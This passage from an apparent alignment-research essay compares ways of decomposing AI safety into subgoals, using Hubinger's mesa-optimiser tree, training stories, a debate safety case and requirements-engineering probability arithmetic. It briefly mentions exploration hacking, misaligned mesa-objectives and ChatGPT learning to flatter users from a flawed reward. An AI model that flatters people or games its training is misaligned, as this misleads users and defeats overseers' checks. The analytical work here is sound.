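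A leaf is testable if developers can find out whether they have achieved it before they rely on the system. They can check on-distribution alignment by looking at what the system does in training. Inner alignment is much harder to check, and *An observation about Hubinger et al.’s framework for learned optimization* questions whether it is clear what agreement between the base objective and a mesa-objective would mean. The base objective is used to select between systems, while a system uses its mesa-objective to select between actions. Hubinger's 2020 definition partly answers this by judging a policy by the base objective, but developers still have to find out what the mesa-objective is to apply the definition.

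The last criterion is whether each leaf can be assigned to a single component or team. In KAOS, a goal is a leaf only if it meets this criterion. Researchers have disagreed about how much the criterion matters for alignment.

### Do the solutions have to fit together?

In the discussion of Demski's revised graph, one commenter argued that a complete set of necessary subgoals can still be a bad way to divide the problem. A good subproblem should involve only a few components of the system, ideally just one. In present-day machine learning, these components include the training objective, the training data, the training algorithm, the network's architecture and its initial parameters. Ideally, outer alignment would depend only on the training objective, and inner alignment only on the architecture, the initial parameters and the training algorithm. The commenter acknowledged that some awkward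 issues would have to be separated out first.

Dividing the problem this way is meant to let people solve one subproblem without creating trouble for those working on another. The commenter compared it to programmers avoiding editing the same files. In the worst split, every subproblem involves the same component.

Many alignment subproblems are more like specialties than components. One engineer can design an aircraft's engine and another its wing fairly separately if they agree on how the two attach, but an engineer responsible for the aircraft's weight has to work with the designers of every part. Capability robustness is like weight because it is a property of the whole trained system, and a change to the data, the architecture or the objective can affect it.

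A reply in the same discussion defended less tidy splits, using the example of logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Scott Garrabrant listed several properties such a method should have. He found methods that each had one property, then methods that had more and more of them, until he found one that had them all. The final method has no separate parts corresponding to the original properties. Similarly, a way to achieve objective robustness could be valuable even if it didn't fit with anybody's solution to the other subproblems, because it might inspire one that did. The reply agreed that a cleanly separable split is better if we can find one.

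Both arguments seem right, but they apply to different uses of a decomposition. Separability matters when several teams must build one system. Logical induction shows that subproblems can guide research even when they aren't separable. But it is a favourable example, because a mathematician can prove that a candidate method has a given property. Researchers who think they have achieved objective robustness may have no comparable way to check, so they could spend years building on a solution that doesn't work.

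### Five decompositions compared

The table applies the criteria to five decompositions, using the results of the earlier checks.

| Decomposition | Do the parts entail the goal? | Main assumptions | Where most of the difficulty lies | Can developers test the parts? | Can separate teams take the parts? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hubinger's tree | Only with four extra conditions | The system is a mesa-optimiser and behaves as its mesa-objective would suggest | Capability robustness, once it rules out catastrophic mistakes | Training scores don't reveal the mesa-objective | No, because the harm from a shortfall depends on both the objective and the system's competence |
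| Generalisation-focused path | Only if someone finds a suitable meaning for "acceptably" | Training generalises to situations it didn't include | Robustness | Yes in training; elsewhere only by sampling | Partly, though the same data and training method affect both parts |
| Reward specification with adequate policy learning | Yes, if both parts use the same ε | The world model is accurate for the policy that training finds | Scoring every policy, including in rare situations | Only relative to the world model | Largely, once the teams agree on ε |
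| Training stories | Yes, for the finished model, if every model that meets the training goal is safe and training produces one | Known forces push training towards the right model | Describing the model precisely and showing that training will produce it | There is no agreed measure of how far a model is from the goal | Partly, because both parts depend on the same description of the model |
| Debate safety case | Yes, for one agent, if the error limit holds within every run | The datacentre is isolated, the judges are sound and the list of threats is complete | Showing that training makes errors rare | Only some; there was no known way to rule out exploration hacking in May 2025 | Partly, because some claims need new research as well as routine work |

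The debate case does fairly well partly because its top goal is much narrower, so adding up the results in each row to pick a winner would be a mistake. Its top goal concerns one agent in an offline datacentre, while Hubinger's concerns any AI system anywhere. A fair comparison would require restating both for the same system in the same setting. Hubinger's tree might look better if its top goal also covered only one agent in an offline datacentre.

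Several decompositions also do well on one criterion at the expense of another. Reward specification with adequate policy learning has a simple, valid entailment, but one of its parts has to score a policy on everything it might do. We could repair Hubinger's tree by strengthening capability robustness, but that leaf would then be about as hard as the top goal. When a revised decomposition passes a test the old one failed, it is worth checking which leaf or assumption now contains the difficulty.

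Moving the difficulty can still be worthwhile. The reward team and the training team can agree on a number, ε, and then work without knowing much about each other's methods. The training goal plays the same role in a training story, but it describes how a model thinks, and two teams could easily interpret that description differently.

### When is the difference only in the grouping?

Some decompositions have the same leaves and differ only in which leaves they combine first, like the two routes in Demski's first merged graph. If both routes use the same definitions, the leaves entail the top goal on both routes or on neither, because "A and B, and also C" means the same as "A, and also B and C".

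The grouping can still affect whether each step of the argument works. Suppose an ambulance must arrive within 14 minutes of the report, and the service allows 3 minutes to allocate an ambulance, 3 to mobilise it and 8 for the drive. These add up to 14, so the leaves guarantee the top goal. Now suppose someone combines the first two into an intermediate goal that an ambulance is mobilised within 10 minutes of the report. The leaves entail this goal, but 10 and 8 add up to 18, so the intermediate goal and the drive limit don't entail arrival within 14 minutes. The leaves are sufficient, but the tree doesn't show it, because the intermediate goal allows four more minutes than the two leaves under it.

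Grouping also affects the value of a half-finished project. Developers who have achieved only intent alignment may have a well-meaning system that makes terrible mistakes, while those who have achieved only robustness may have a system that is very good at pursuing a bad base objective. Developers would probably prefer different safeguards in each case, even though Demski's two original routes have the same three leaves.

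We can test whether two decompositions differ only in grouping by replacing each leaf in one with its counterpart in the other and checking whether anything changes. Demski's revised routes fail this test, as we saw with the robot pharmacist.

### From obstacles to probabilities

For goals that only have to hold most of the time, requirements engineers can calculate how far a refinement falls short. They estimate how often each leaf obstacle occurs, combine these estimates up the obstacle tree, and work out how likely each goal is to hold, ending with the top goal. Van Lamsweerde does this for the ambulance service, which has to reach at least 95% of incidents within 14 minutes.

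1. A mobilised ambulance is in an unfamiliar area 20% of the time, and its GPS is broken 10% of the time. When both happen, the crew gets lost 95% of the time. The chance of getting lost this way is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.019.
2. Ambulances also get stuck in traffic 2% of the time and break down 0.5% of the time. Of the ambulances that are lost, stuck or broken down, 99%, 98% and 100% respectively arrive late. The chance that at least one of these problems makes an ambulance late is 1 − (1 − 0.019 × 0.99)(1 − 0.02 × 0.98)(1 − 0.005), or about 0.043. A mobilised ambulance therefore arrives on time with probability 0.957.
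3. At a station, the fax mobilises an ambulance with probability 0.90 and the phone with probability 0.95. Either is enough, so the combined probability is 1 − 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.995.
4. On the road, the service mobilises an allocated ambulance with probability 0.98. If 60% of allocated ambulances are at a station, the overall probability is 0.6 × 0.995 + 0.4 × 0.98 = 0.989.
5. The service allocates an ambulance with probability 0.98. Allocation, mobilisation and the drive all have to succeed, so the top goal holds with probability 0.98 × 0.989 × 0.957, or about 0.928.

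The service misses its 95% target by 2.2 percentage points. It would reach about 96.9% if crews never got lost, got stuck in traffic or broke down. None of these problems alone would bring it below 95%, but any two would. Three teams could each show that their own problem was tolerable by itself, and the service would still miss its target.

The multiplication in the last step relies on the subgoals being independent, meaning that achieving one doesn't change the chance of achieving another. A refinement can be complete, consistent and minimal without having independent subgoals, although van Lamsweerde argues otherwise. Minimality only prevents one subgoal from making another redundant, so two subgoals can pass that test and still tend to fail together. Cailliau calls independence "a difficult condition to guarantee" and gives the example of a system that adds water to a pool of spent nuclear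 fuel. The system has to open a valve and start a pump, and a power cut prevents both. If the valve has opened, we know there is power, so the pump is more likely to be running too.

Shared causes of failure are especially harmful to backups. If the phone failed only when the fax had also failed, the probability of mobilising an ambulance at a station would be 0.95 instead of 0.995. The probability of achieving the top goal would then fall from 92.8% to about 90.2%, even though each device was as reliable as before.

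### A numerical comparison

We can use the same arithmetic to compare two plans for building a safe AI system. Both plans and their numbers are invented. One plan has three leaves and a slightly doubtful refinement. The other has two harder leaves and a more convincing refinement.

| | Three-leaf plan | Two-leaf plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that each leaf holds | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Chance that all the leaves hold, if they are independent | 0.9³ = 0.729 | 0.8² = 0.64 |
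| Confidence in the refinement: the chance that the goal holds if all the leaves do | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Lower bound on the chance that the goal holds | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| The same bound if the leaves may depend on each other in any way | Between 0.56 and 0.72 | Between 0.57 and 0.76 |

The results 0.58 and 0.61 are lower bounds because a goal can hold even if a leaf fails. Let L mean that all the leaves hold. Then

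P(G) = P(L) × P(G | L) + P(¬L) × P(G | ¬L)

The bound includes only the first product. The second can't be negative, but we don't know how large it is. In the three-leaf plan, at least one leaf fails with probability 0.271. Suppose containment prevents a catastrophe in half of those cases. The chance of achieving the goal is then 0.583 + 0.271 × 0.5, or about 0.72. If the two-leaf plan's containment works in only a fifth of the cases where a leaf fails, its chance is 0.608 + 0.36 × 0.2, or 0.68. The three-leaf plan is then more likely to achieve the goal, although its lower bound is worse.

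Dependence changes the bounds because it changes how often all the leaves hold at once. If three leaves each fail 10% of the time, all three hold 70% of the time if they never fail together, and 90% of the time if they always do. When leaves share a cause of failure, as the valve and the pump do, multiplying their probabilities usually understates the chance that they all hold. For backups that share a cause of failure, such as the phone and the fax, treating the failures as independent usually overstates the chance that at least one works.

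### Why invented probabilities can mislead

A small change in one guess can reverse the ranking. Raising our confidence in the three-leaf plan's refinement from 0.8 to 0.85 increases its lower bound to 0.62, which puts it ahead of the other plan. Nobody can judge a plan for aligning a superhuman AI system precisely enough to distinguish 0.8 from 0.85.

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde point out in *Handling Knowledge Uncertainty in Risk-Based Requirements Engineering* (2015) that estimates can be wrong even for ordinary systems. Experts may be biased, and data may be missing, sparse, expensive to obtain or outdated by changes in technology. The paper distinguishes uncertainty about what a system will do, such as whether a sensor will break, from uncertainty about the estimate itself. Engineers can reduce the first kind by changing the system, for instance by adding a second sensor, but they need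 more data or better-informed experts to reduce the second.

Cailliau recommends asking several trained experts who rely on different sources, then combining their estimates and keeping a record of the originals. In one example, two experts put the chance of a power cable failure at 0.3 and 0.1, which gives an average of 0.2 with equal weights. For the Brussels ambulance service, Cailliau got estimates from emergency medical technicians, who know from experience how often things go wrong. No one has comparable experience of superhuman AI systems. If two alignment researchers give a leaf probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, they may well be interpreting the leaf differently, and an average of 0.5 would hide this.

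One improvement is to use ranges instead of single numbers. An expert might say that the most likely share of fires in which smoke detectors are broken is about 2.7%, with a 10% chance that the true rate is below 2.4% and a 10% chance that it is above 3%. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde combine such ranges up the tree to calculate the probability that the top goal misses its target. In their example, people have to get out of a building in at least 98% of fires, but the estimated success rate is between 80% and 90%. If the ranges are sound, the engineers can be sure that the success rate is too low without knowing it exactly.

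Ranges are less helpful for the two AI plans. Suppose each leaf in the three-leaf plan has a probability between 0.8 and 0.95, and confidence in the plan's refinement is between 0.6 and 0.9. The lower bound is then between 0.31 and 0.77. If each leaf in the two-leaf plan has a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, and confidence in that plan's refinement is between 0.9 and 0.99, the lower bound is between 0.44 and 0.80. These ranges overlap so much that they give little reason to prefer either plan.

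The amount of detail in a plan can also distort the result. Suppose someone gives a leaf a probability of 0.9, then splits it into three parts and, out of habit, gives each part 0.9 as well. The combined probability falls to 0.73, although the plan hasn't changed. Vague plans therefore tend to look better than careful ones.

The arithmetic may be more useful for deciding what to work on. In the three-leaf plan, making one leaf certain would raise the bound from 0.58 to 0.65, while making the refinement certain would raise it to 0.73, so it would make sense to look for missing subgoals before trying to perfect any single leaf. In the two-leaf plan, making one leaf certain would raise the bound from 0.61 to 0.76, while making the refinement certain would raise it only to 0.64. These priorities stay the same under fairly large changes in the guesses. When engineers can't estimate even rough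 numbers, they can use a scale from "unlikely" to "very likely", which doesn't look more precise than it is.

### When is an incomplete split still useful?

An incomplete split may still contain subgoals worth achieving. Under Cailliau's version of minimality for partial refinements, every subgoal must raise the probability of the goal, but it need not make the split complete. For example, fixing the reward that taught ChatGPT to flatter people made the model better, even though it could still fail in many other ways.

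A subgoal may also matter to many different plans. *The Plan* (2023) describes a strategy of focusing on bottlenecks, which are subproblems that block many possible routes to aligned AI. Building better tools for finding out what a trained model is pursuing would be a good candidate, because they could help test inner alignment in Hubinger's tree and check whether a model meets the goal of a training story. Work on these tools could still be useful if one of these decompositions turned out to be beyond repair.

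Using an incomplete split to decide whether a system is safe to release is much riskier than using it to plan research. Researchers who discover a missing subgoal lose some time but can add it to their agenda, whereas developers may discover it only when the system fails. If the failure is mild and they can retrain the system, as in Christiano's low-stakes setting, a partial refinement with a high enough probability may be acceptable. If one failure could be catastrophic, they need a reason to think that nothing important is missing, or a safeguard that would still work if something were.
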